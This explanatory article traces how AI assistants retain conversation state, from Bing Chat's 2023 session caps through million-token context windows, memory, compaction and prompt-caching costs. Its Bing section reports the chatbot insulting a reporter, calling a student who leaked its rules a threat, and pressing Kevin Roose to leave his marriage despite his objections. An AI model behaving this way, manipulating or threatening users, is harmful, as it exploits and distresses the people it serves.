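# From Session Caps to Million-Token Contexts and Persistent Memory in AI Assistants

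## How an assistant keeps or loses information

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests by running a large language model, which takes in text and generates a continuation. The best-known assistants are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Most people use them in conversations, which work only if later replies take account of what came before. The company that runs the assistant decides how much of the earlier text reaches the model and for how long, and companies have changed their approach a great deal. Copilot began in February 2023 as a chat feature of the search engine Bing, and Microsoft soon began to end every conversation there after five exchanges. By April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations, and in March 2026 Anthropic began to sell models that take in about 750,000 words at once with no surcharge for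 length.

### Why the software sends everything again

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A chat does not change them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 for the model of that name, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so any information the model uses about a user's plans for October has to reach it as text. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, similarly distinguishes the data used to train a model from the text the model can refer to while it generates a reply, which the guide describes as a kind of "working memory".

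OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", which means that the model retains nothing from one request to the next. To continue a conversation, the software around the model therefore has to send all the earlier messages again, followed by the new one.

Suppose a user planning a dinner says that a guest is allergic to peanuts and asks for a main course. The assistant proposes a curry. The user asks for a starter in her second message and a dessert in her third. At the first turn (one user message and the assistant's reply), the model receives only the first message. At the second, it receives that message, its reply about the curry, and the request for a starter. At the third, it receives all of these again, plus its reply about the starter and the request for a dessert. The dessert request doesn't mention peanuts, so if the model leaves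 them out, it does so because it has received the first message again.

Now she opens a new chat and asks for a dessert again. In this reset, the software discards the history, so the model receives only her new message, which doesn't mention the allergy. The old conversation may still appear in her list of chats and remain on the company's servers, but it doesn't affect the reply unless another mechanism brings it back.

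Because the conversation is resent at every turn, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Models process text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. When Anthropic enlarged Claude's capacity to 100,000 tokens in 2023, it said this was around 75,000 words. If each user message has 20 tokens and each reply has 100, the model's input is 20 tokens at the first turn, 140 at the second and 260 at the third. In general, with *u* tokens per message and *r* per reply, the input at turn *k* is *ku* + (*k* − 1)*r*, and the total over *n* turns is *un*(*n* + 1)/2 + *rn*(*n* − 1)/2. After 50 turns, the conversation is 6,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 148,000 tokens of input.

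Companies can store the conversation history so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. OpenAI's single responses expire after 30 days, but its conversation objects are not subject to that limit. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a trial feature that holds a conversation until five minutes after the last request. The model still has no memory of its own, and when a developer links a new request to a stored response, OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input.

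According to the same Anthropic guide, the earlier replies that a developer sends back need not come from Claude. A developer can invent them, and the model will continue from a conversation that never took place, because the text in the request is the only record it has.

That text also differs from what the user sees. It usually opens with a system prompt, in which the company or developer tells the assistant how to behave, and it can include tool descriptions, search results, images and whole documents. Many current models also generate reasoning before each reply. Anthropic's software removes that reasoning from the history at later turns for its older models, but keeps it by default for newer ones, which among the Opus models means Claude Opus 4.5 onwards.

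### Four devices and what survives under each

A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, from a fresh start to its end. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools. Accumulated state is everything from earlier interaction that still influences the model's next output, whether as full history, summaries, memories or notes. Four mechanisms determine how much state accumulates, and they differ in what survives, who selects it, and how long it lasts.

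The bluntest method is the session cap, a fixed limit on the number of turns in a session, after which the software clears the whole history without selecting anything to keep. Microsoft set the limit at five turns in *The new Bing & Edge*, saying that very long sessions could confuse the model. After the fifth turn, the user had to click a broom icon to start a new topic.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, as Gartenberg explains to Google's readers in *What is a long context window?* The input, the reply and any reasoning all count towards it. As long as there is room, every word of the session stays in the window unchanged. When the window is full, the software can refuse the request, as Anthropic's developer interface does when the input alone is too long, or drop the oldest messages first, as some chat applications do.

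Cross-session memory is information that the software stores from earlier sessions and places in the context of later ones. At the start of a session, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads a file of notes that the model wrote in previous sessions, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever limit comes first. In an illustration by Anthropic, the notes take up 680 tokens and come right after a 4,200-token system prompt. ChatGPT draws on more sources, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected applications such as Gmail. Users can ask ChatGPT to save a fact, but the software also selects material by itself. Deleting a chat does not automatically delete the memories saved from it.

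Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, so that the session can continue. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, it runs either when the developer chooses or when the session reaches a set number of tokens, and the latest turns can stay word for word while the summary covers the older ones. OpenAI encrypts its version and does not intend people to read it, so developers cannot inspect it to check whether an instruction was kept. Claude's consumer application summarises long chats automatically, but Anthropic keeps the full chat so that the model can refer back to it.

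| Device | What survives | Who selects it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session cap | The whole session up to the limit, then nothing | Nobody; the company only fixes the number of turns | Until the last permitted turn |
| Context window | Every token of the session that fits, word for word | Nobody while there is room; the software once the window is full | Until the session ends or the window overflows |
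| Cross-session memory | Selected facts, notes or summaries from earlier sessions | The user, the model or a background process | Across sessions, until someone deletes it or the software revises it |
| Compaction | A shorter version of the history, sometimes with recent turns intact | Usually the model that writes the summary, following a prompt from the company or developer | Until the next compaction or the end of the session |

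One product can keep or lose information in several of these ways. A ChatGPT conversation may begin with memories from last year and then fill up with new messages. A coding agent may compact its history many times before it finishes a task.

The differences matter most for a standing instruction, a rule that a user gives once and intends to apply from then on, such as "delete nothing until I confirm". The rule works only while its words, or a faithful version of them, are in the text that the model receives, because no setting inside the model holds it. A session cap removes the instruction along with everything else. In a context window with room to spare, it stays verbatim among a growing amount of other text. Under compaction or memory, it survives only if the summary or the stored notes include it. Drift, the gradual shift of a model's behaviour away from its intended character or instructions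 as a session lengthens, is a different problem because it can happen while the original instruction is still there in full.

### Rate limits and retraining

A rate limit restricts use per hour or day and leaves the conversation's history intact. Microsoft announced both a rate limit of 50 turns a day and a session cap of five turns. A user could therefore hold ten full conversations in a day, but no information carried over from one to the next.

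In its help pages, Anthropic also distinguishes usage limits, which cover all of a person's conversations over a period, from length limits, which apply to a single conversation. Despite its name, Anthropic's "session limit" is a rate limit in the sense used here. It resets every five hours, and a user who reaches it can return to the same chat after waiting. The two kinds of limit interact because long conversations use up the allowance faster.

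Memory is also easy to confuse with training on user data. When ChatGPT mentions a user's toddler in a new chat, the software has probably put a sentence about the toddler into the context. Training on the user's chats would instead change the model's weights, which all its users share, and would take effect only when OpenAI released the new version. Users control memory in the personalisation settings, while a data setting named "Improve the model for everyone" determines whether OpenAI may train on a personal account's chats and memories. A user can turn either off and leave the other on. OpenAI does not train on content from business and education workspaces by default, although memory can still operate there. Deleting a saved memory keeps it out of future chats but cannot undo training that has already happened.

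### Timeline, February 2023 to September 2026

- **February 2023:** Microsoft limits Bing Chat to five turns per session and 50 per day.
- **May 2023:** Anthropic expands Claude's context window from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens.
- **13 February 2024:** OpenAI begins to test memory with a small share of ChatGPT users, as it announces in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024).
- **April 2024:** OpenAI launches saved memories, by the date in its own later history, OpenAI's *Dreaming*.
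- **May 2024:** Google (2024) gives subscribers to Gemini Advanced a one-million-token window in Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- **27 June 2024:** Google opens a two-million-token window to all developers, as announced by Kilpatrick, Basu Mallick and Kofman (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2*.
- **5 September 2024:** OpenAI makes memory available to free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users.
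- **10 April 2025:** OpenAI extends ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past conversations, for paying subscribers first.
- **19 November 2025:** OpenAI releases its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction, described in OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025).
- **March 2026:** Anthropic removes the surcharge on million-token requests to two models, in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.
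- **4 June 2026:** OpenAI begins to roll out a memory system that a background process keeps up to date, as reported in Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.
- **3 September 2026:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*; its window holds 1,050,000 tokens, with a higher price for prompts above 272,000.

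"Two years" fairly describes the 26 months between Bing's caps in February 2023 and ChatGPT's memory of all past chats in April 2025, but other changes came later. OpenAI released its first model trained for compaction seven months after ChatGPT's memory change, and Anthropic offered million-token windows at standard price in March 2026, three years after Microsoft's limit of five turns.

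## Session caps: Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Its chat feature ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release to the public until March, and it could search the web before replying. At first, sessions had no length limit. On 17 February Microsoft limited sessions to five turns, and by early June it had raised the limit to 30.

### Ten days in February

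Testers soon published conversations that had gone wrong. The chatbot complained to Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, about press coverage of its errors, then called him ugly, short and overweight, and finally compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had posted the chatbot's confidential rules on Twitter, asked for its honest opinion of him. It called him talented and curious but also "a threat to my security and privacy", according to Tech Newsday's *Bing chatbot threatens user*.

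The fullest record comes from Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist who talked to Bing for two hours on the evening of 14 February. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) admits that he pushed the chatbot to test its limits. The newspaper also printed the whole transcript, so readers can count the turns.

Roose sent 61 messages. For the first 14 turns, Bing's replies were mostly cheerful, and it did not disclose its rules. At turn 15 he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that a person represses, and at turn 16 he asked Bing to describe its own with as little filtering as possible. The reply included the line "I want to be alive". At turns 21 and 25 Bing began to list destructive acts, and each time a filter replaced the text with a stock message, but the filter did not remove a similar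 list at turn 24. Roose kept pressing, and by turn 28 Bing had called him manipulative and asked him to go away.

Roose apologised, and the tone became friendly again. At turn 42 he wrote that he trusted and liked the chatbot. Two turns later the chatbot gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it during development, and declared its love for him. Most of its remaining replies returned to that theme. When Roose mentioned his marriage, the chatbot told him he did not love his spouse. At turn 59 he asked for help buying a rake and got an ordinary list of shopping advice, but the last message of the night was again about love.

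### Microsoft's two explanations

On 15 February, the day before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft published a review of the first week. It reported that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up". It also said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or did not fit the intended tone.

The company offered two explanations. One was that a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering. The whole history is resent at every turn, so the model has more and more text to sort through. The other was that the model sometimes reflects the user's tone. Boing Boing's *Bing I will not harm you unless you harm me first* (2023) points out that the training text comes from people who get upset when someone challenges their dignity, so a challenged chatbot produces similar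 text. Long sessions may also give the model more anger to reflect. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that among conversations of at least 12 user turns, the share of user messages with insults or threats rose from 0.53% at turn 2 to 1.25% at turn 12.

Roose's transcript partly supports the second explanation. When he appealed to Bing "as a friend" to continue, it refused, also "as a friend". When he said he trusted and liked it, it said the same to him. After the chatbot declared its love, however, mirroring no longer fits. Roose wrote that he didn't believe it, that he was uncomfortable and that he was happily married, and the replies became more insistent. Confusion about the question doesn't fit well either. At turn 58, he asked which programming languages the chatbot knew. It restated the question correctly, named Python, C++ and Java,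 and then returned to the subject of love.

The chatbot's own earlier output was probably another influence. Bing's replies were much longer than Roose's messages, so they made up most of the history the model was continuing, and language models tend to continue patterns in their input. From turn 41 to the end, 16 of the 21 replies close with the same three questions: "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" A single conversation can't establish the cause. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had professed love, but he thought the conversation's length and range might have contributed.

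Microsoft said in its review that such behaviour took a lot of prompting and that most people would not see it. A spokesperson told Fortune that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages (Prakash, 2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*). Two days after the review, Microsoft added that about 1% had 50 or more. If the company counted only users' messages, a tenth of conversations reached 15 questions, the length at which it had seen trouble. If it also counted Bing's replies, 15 questions would make about 30 messages, and the share would be between 1% and 10%. Sessions of that length were not rare, though many of them may have gone well.

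### The cap and how Microsoft loosened it

On 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per session and 50 per day, with the history cleared after each session. It cited usage data showing that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns.

Those figures describe how long people talked, not how the chatbot's behaviour changed as conversations grew longer. Microsoft did not explain why it chose five when it had reported trouble at 15. It most likely chose five because that was the lowest cap that most users would not notice. The cap left a wide margin, since the last reply in a session could follow at most four earlier exchanges, whereas the declaration of love to Roose followed 43.

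Users who did notice the limit complained, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media. The limit made the chatbot much less useful for tasks that take several rounds of correction, such as coding. Microsoft began to raise it after four days.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Reason or evidence that Microsoft gave |
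|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Long sessions confuse the model; most users need no more than five turns |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Users want longer chats |
| Early March | 8 | 100 | None reported; an executive confirmed the change on Twitter |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Progress with "quality of experience" |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | None |
| Late March | 20 | 200 | A weekend trial had gone well |
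| Early June | 30 | 300 | None |

*Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) dates the first increase to 21 February. In its announcement, *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" and said it intended to bring back longer chats. It also planned to stop counting ordinary searches towards the daily total. The daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February, before the next change to the session cap.

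Microsoft raised the cap to eight turns without a blog post. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* reports that Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, confirmed the increase on Twitter. The cap then briefly fell back to six, which Parakhin called a regression. On 8 March Yusuf Mehdi, the executive in charge of consumer marketing, announced an increase to ten turns. Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat’s restrictive turn limits* (2023) reproduces his message, in which he wrote that steady progress had given the company "confidence to expand the testing".

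According to OnMSFT (2023), Microsoft raised the cap to 15 turns on 13 March, 24 days after imposing it. This again allowed sessions as long as those in which Microsoft had reported trouble. Endicott (2023) notes in *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* that Bing was already using GPT-4 when OpenAI announced it on 14 March, so a new model does not explain the increase.

None of these announcements included a test result. The closest was a statement by Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president, about the increase to 20 turns. He said the company had tried it over the weekend and everything seemed to be working well, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). He did not say what the company had measured or how many long sessions the trial covered.

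Microsoft did have a way to test long conversations. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the product's safeguards from April, describes it:

1. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that could lead to harmful content.
2. A second chatbot played the user and held simulated conversations with Bing.
3. GPT-4 labelled the results, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with those of people.
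4. Microsoft turned the labels into a score for how well Bing avoided harmful content.

The company said it updated these measurements whenever the product changed, so it may well have tested each increase, but it published no scores. It listed harmful content, ungrounded claims and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) as harms, but not repetition or unwanted changes of tone.

Even a published score would have been hard to interpret, because Microsoft was changing other things too. It added settings that let users choose a more precise or more creative style. In release notes from early March, Microsoft said it had improved behaviours that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial". If long sessions went better in late March than in February, these changes may have been responsible.

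A month after launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge progress from first month* reported an average of about three chats per session. Users could not go beyond eight turns for most of that month, so the average is weak evidence of how long they wanted to talk.

With the last increase, Microsoft also let users reopen a conversation that had reached the old limit and continue from where it had stopped, according to its *Bing Preview Release Notes*. In February, users had lost the history when a session ended, but by June Microsoft kept it.

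### Safety, quality or reputation

In February Microsoft presented the cap as a fix for quality problems. In its posts, it mentioned confusion, repetition and tone, and said the changes would "help focus the chat sessions". In March the company's president, Brad Smith, discussed the chatbot's behavior in terms of safety. In an interview for CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, he agreed that the chatbot had "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of prompting and said engineers had fixed the problem in 24 hours. CBS reported that part of the fix was to limit the number of questions and the length of conversations.

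By April, Microsoft had included the turn limit in its list of measures against harm and misuse, under the heading "Limiting conversational drift". The entry listed the same symptoms as before: repetitive, unhelpful or off-tone replies. It was still in the version that Microsoft (2024) published a year after the launch, when the company was still looking for other ways to deal with the problem.

The cap had a safety function, whatever Microsoft called it. Bing's filters checked prompts and replies for harmful content, and in Roose's session they caught three answers about hacking, viruses and similar subjects. They did not stop the long series of messages urging Roose to leave his marriage. None of those messages contained dangerous information. For a lonelier or more suggestible user, the harm would have come from their persistence, which a cap on session length directly limits.

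The timing suggests that Microsoft imposed the cap to protect its reputation. On 15 February it was considering an optional tool for refreshing the context. Roose's column appeared on 16 February, and on 17 February Microsoft made the reset compulsory after five turns. It reported no new finding about the model in those two days. Mehdi told NPR, in the report carried by WHYY, that the bad conversations were "literally a handful of examples" among as many as a million testers. If so, their frequency alone can hardly explain a limit on everybody. Microsoft had also been embarrassed by Tay, a chatbot it withdrew within days of its 2016 launch after users led it into racist abuse. Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, describes Microsoft and OpenAI as racing to reassure the public.

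Some evidence suggests that Microsoft was not only protecting its reputation. Scott told Roose on 15 February, before the column came out, that Microsoft might experiment with shorter conversations, and by then the company had linked the trouble to long conversations. But he was speaking to a reporter who already had the transcript. Microsoft chose to limit length because of the chatbot's behaviour, though publicity probably explains why it acted so quickly and set the limit so low.

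Microsoft maintained that it could hardly have found the problem earlier. In a post on 21 February, it said that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate sessions, and Scott said that they would be impossible to discover in the lab. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that the release had not been responsible, given how many people the product would reach. There had also been at least one warning. Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, lists a forum post from 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, in which a user in India with access to an early preview complained that the chatbot was misbehaving. The complaint shows that the behaviour could appear outside a two-hour interview with a journalist, but not how common it was.

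### The web as an accidental memory

A session cap stops behavior that depends on the session's history, because after the reset the model no longer receives the user's provocations, its own declarations or the pattern its replies had fallen into. Roose could have had the same effect at any time by starting a new conversation, as he acknowledged in his column. The cap did this automatically for users who would not have thought to start over or did not want to.

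A session cap cannot stop a bad reply that comes at the start of a conversation. Bing Chat described von Hagen as a threat in answer to his opening question, so even a cap of one turn would have allowed it. More strangely, the reply depended on an earlier conversation that the model should have had no access to.

According to Microsoft's April account, the software sent the model four things with each request: the user's prompt, the recent conversation history, the system prompt and the top web search results. Clearing the session emptied only the history. The search results could still contain reports of what Bing had written before, and they reached the model in a few steps:

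1. A user had a conversation with Bing and published it, or a journalist wrote about it.
2. The page became available to Bing's search engine.
3. In a new session, somebody asked about the people involved or about Bing itself.
4. The software searched the web and placed text from the results in the model's context.
5. The model generated a reply that took account of the earlier conversation.

Von Hagen had posted the chatbot's rules on Twitter some days before he asked for its opinion. Boing Boing's copy of an exchange shows that Bing searched for his name and for "Bing Chat" before it answered. In his own post, *Sydney aka Bing found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*, he quotes a line in which Bing asked him not to try to hack it "again". The model kept no record of a first attempt, so "again" makes sense only because there was a record on the web.

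Other cases are similar, although the route is less certain. Willison's timeline includes an Ars Technica report of 14 February, whose headline said that Bing Chat "loses its mind" when given an article from the same site. Someone supplied that article, so Bing didn't need to search for it. Bing's replies to O'Brien began with complaints about earlier news coverage. In Roose's conversation, Bing wrote as early as turn 4 that hackers had leaked its instructions online. Roose had just mentioned that its code name was widely reported, and the transcript doesn't show whether the rest came from a search or the model made it up.

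Published conversations that return in this way are accumulated state too. They work much like cross-session memory, though nobody designed them as memory. A memory feature normally stores information for one user, whereas a news article about Bing could influence replies to anyone whose question retrieved it. Journalists had in effect chosen what to keep, and they chose the most bizarre conversations, so the material misrepresented how the chatbot usually behaved. A bad conversation was also more likely to return if it got more attention. Microsoft said that its search ranking gave heavy weight to relevance, credibility and freshness, all of which would favour a recent article in a major newspaper.

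Whether or not the hostile replies that followed amount to a grievance, a session cap could not remove the information, because it was stored outside the session. Microsoft could have filtered pages about Bing out of the results, but then its search engine would have hidden news about itself. It could also have told the model not to discuss the subject, and it moved toward this second option. When the cap was introduced, testers also began to see a stock reply in which Bing said it preferred not to continue the conversation. The published transcripts stayed online, however, and clicking the broom icon did not affect them.

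## Long context windows

In May 2023, Anthropic announced that it had enlarged Claude's context window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, and that conversations could now "go on for hours or even days". Microsoft was still ending every Bing conversation after 20 turns. That cap limited what the model did with a long history, while the 9,000-token window had limited how much history Claude could process at all. By 2026, Claude's context window was about a hundred times larger than 9,000 tokens.

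### From 9,000 tokens to a million

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could process 2,048 tokens at once. The standard version of GPT-4, from March 2023, could process 8,192, or about 6,000 words. A chat with short messages and replies, at 120 tokens per turn, could run for 68 turns before it overflowed that window, but a single long report would fill it.

| Date | Model | Window in tokens | Availability at the time |
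|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Claude | 100,000 | Developers |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | Developers, in preview |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | Developers and Claude Pro subscribers |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | A limited group of testers |
| June 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,000,000 | All developers |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | About 1,000,000 | Developers |
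| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,000,000 | Developers, in a trial |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000,000 | Developers, at the standard price |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | Developers, with a surcharge on long prompts |

The early announcements were mostly about documents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) equates 200,000 tokens with more than 500 pages and suggests uploading whole codebases, financial filings or the *Iliad*. It also warns that a reply could take a few minutes.

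By late 2026, leading models usually had context windows of a million tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, has a window of that size, and so does Google's mid-priced Gemini 4 Neon, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026). TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, lists a 1,050,000-token window for OpenAI's model.

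Context windows had largely stopped growing by then. Google's two-million-token window of June 2024 was still about twice as large as any of these, and Google had since reduced its own. Price Per Token's *Google API Pricing (Updated 2025)* (2025) lists 2,000,000 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro but 1,048,576 for its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Maximum reply length has continued to grow. According to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, Gemini 4 can generate up to a million tokens in a single reply, compared with a maximum of 128,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

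### Why length was expensive

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and in each layer it uses a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For a user who mentioned a peanut allergy twenty messages ago, this is how the allergy can affect a dessert recipe. Attention works as follows:

1. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value.
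2. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, including its own, and gets a score for each.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It averages the values using those weights, and the result feeds into the rest of the layer.

Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, which pick up different relations between tokens.

A prompt of *n* tokens therefore requires *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons in every head of every layer. That is about 40 million for 9,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens, so a prompt 111 times as long needs over 12,000 times as many comparisons.

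Most of the other work in a model requires the same amount of computation for each token regardless of its position, so attention dominates only in long texts. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. Its 70 billion weights require roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, and attention adds about 2.6 million for each earlier token. Attention exceeds the rest of the model's computation at around 53,000 tokens, and at the millionth token it would require almost 19 times as much.

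Memory is the other expense. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when new ones arrive, so the software stores them instead of computing them again for every word of the reply. This store is called the KV cache, and it grows with each token:

*KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens*

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and it typically uses 2 bytes per number. Each token has both a key and a value, so storing them takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB. A token is about four letters of English text, so its keys and values take up tens of thousands of times more memory than the text itself.

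| Tokens | KV cache of Llama 3.1 70B | The same model without shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 2.7 GB | 21 GB |
| 131,072 | 43 GB | 344 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 328 GB | 2.6 TB |

The last row is hypothetical, since Meta's model accepts only about 131,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the cache for one conversation would be more than twice the size of the model's weights, which take up 140 GB. It would fill four of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI hardware of 2023 and 2024, and part of a fifth. All users of a server share one copy of the weights, but every conversation needs its own cache, so one million-token session uses memory that could have held about 120 sessions of 8,000 tokens. Generating the reply is also slow, because the chips must read the whole cache for every token they produce.

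### What made it affordable

Engineers tackled these problems separately. The right-hand column of the table shows what Llama's cache would need if each of its 64 query heads had its own keys and values, as in the original 2017 design. In 2019 Noam Shazeer, then at Google, proposed that all the heads in a layer share a single set. This saved a lot of memory but reduced quality somewhat. In 2023 other Google researchers nearly eliminated the loss by having small groups of heads share keys and values. Llama's 64 query heads form eight groups, which cuts the cache to an eighth. Some later models save more by storing the keys and values in compressed form or by restricting attention in most layers to the nearest few thousand tokens.

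Early attention kernels, the low-level programs that compute attention on the chip, wasted memory by writing the full table of scores to the chip's main memory before using it. For 100,000 tokens the table has ten billion entries, which at 2 bytes each take up 20 GB for one head in one layer. FlashAttention, a faster kernel that Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, works through the table in small blocks that fit into the chip's fastest memory and keeps running totals, without ever storing the whole table. The number of comparisons and the result stay the same, but the memory needed for the scores no longer grows with the square of the length.

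A model also has to represent the order of tokens. Many current models do this by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score between two tokens reflects the distance between them. If training used only texts of up to 8,000 tokens, a distance of 50,000 produces combinations of angles that never occurred in training, and the model's output degrades badly. Researchers at Meta showed in 2023 that they could scale the positions of a longer text down to the original range and then adapt the model with brief further training. Slowing the rotation has a similar effect. Meta did this in Llama 3.1 and also lengthened the largest version's training texts in six stages, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

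OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architecture of their flagship models, so outsiders can't tell which of these methods the million-token windows of 2026 use. The companies do list prices for prompt caching.

In the earlier example of a 50-turn chat, the model had already processed 142,100 of the 148,000 input tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* describes prompt caching as reusing those processed portions instead of processing them again. In effect, the company keeps the KV cache for a while after the reply. When the next request begins with exactly the same text, the software loads the stored keys and values and processes only the new text.

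The match must start at the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. If a developer changes one word at the start of a 900,000-token prompt, all the stored data after that word becomes useless. Adding a word at the end requires almost no new computation.

The discount for cached text grew in the second half of 2026. A cached token costs a tenth of the normal input price on most Claude models, but a fortieth on Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* dates to 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens, which is also a fortieth. At the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, cached tokens cost a tenth of the input price on GPT-6 Astra and a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra. Google made the same change between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4.

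Caching costs the companies money, since the stored data occupies memory while nobody is using it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google charged separately for storage, at $4.50 to hold a million tokens for an hour, compared with $4 to process a million tokens from scratch in a long prompt. Anthropic includes storage in the price of writing to the cache, which is 1.25 times the input price for data kept five minutes and twice the input price for data kept an hour.

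### The price of a 900,000-token request

Suppose a developer loads a large codebase and a long work history, 900,000 tokens in all, into a model that costs $5 per million input tokens. The input for one request costs 0.9 × $5 = $4.50, which may be reasonable for a single question about the code. But an agent sends a new request after nearly every action, such as opening a file or running a test, and can easily make 100 requests in one task. Without caching, the input for those requests costs $450.

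Claude Opus 4.8 is a current model at this price. Anthropic charges $6.25 per million tokens for a five-minute cache write on it and $0.50 for a read. The first request costs 0.9 × $6.25 = $5.63, and each of the other 99 costs 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45. The total is $50.18, which is 89% less than without caching. At $25 per million output tokens, 100 replies of 1,000 tokens each add only $2.50.

This calculation ignores the text that each action adds to the history and assumes that no gap between requests exceeds five minutes. According to Anthropic, each cache read restarts the five-minute clock. If the user goes to lunch in the middle of the task, the next request has to write everything again for $5.63. If all 100 requests arrived too late, the bill would be $562.50, more than without caching. The one-hour cache costs $9 to write and brings the total to $53.55, slightly more than with the five-minute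 cache, but it allows gaps of up to an hour.

The same 100 requests cost quite different amounts on other models:

| Model | One request without caching | 100 requests without caching | 100 requests with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | $2.70 | $270 | $16.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3.60 | $360 | $22.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $4.50 | $450 | $50.18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7.20 | $720 | $26.82 |
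| GPT-6.2 Astra | $14.40 | $1,440 | $89.28 |

These totals use each company's standard rates in early December 2026 and the shortest cache available. For Gemini, they exclude any storage fee and the write price that Google will introduce on 12 January 2027, which would add $0.68. With caching, Fable 5.2 costs only slightly more than Opus 5.5 despite its doubled input price, because cached text costs $0.20 per million tokens on both.

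With GPT-6.2 Astra, input and cached text cost twice as much when a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, and the higher rate applies to the whole request. A prompt costs $2.18 at the threshold and $4.35 with one more token. Anthropic removed its own surcharge from larger models in March 2026, but its small Claude Haiku 5.5 still costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. Cached tokens count towards the 100,000-token threshold, so caching does not keep a prompt below it.

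Some products offer no cache discount. In Google's live voice service, every turn includes all the earlier speech, up to a limit the developer sets, and Google bills for it each time. At 25 tokens per second, an hour of speech comes to 90,000 tokens, and processing it again for one more turn costs about $0.27 at the rate for Gemini 3.8.

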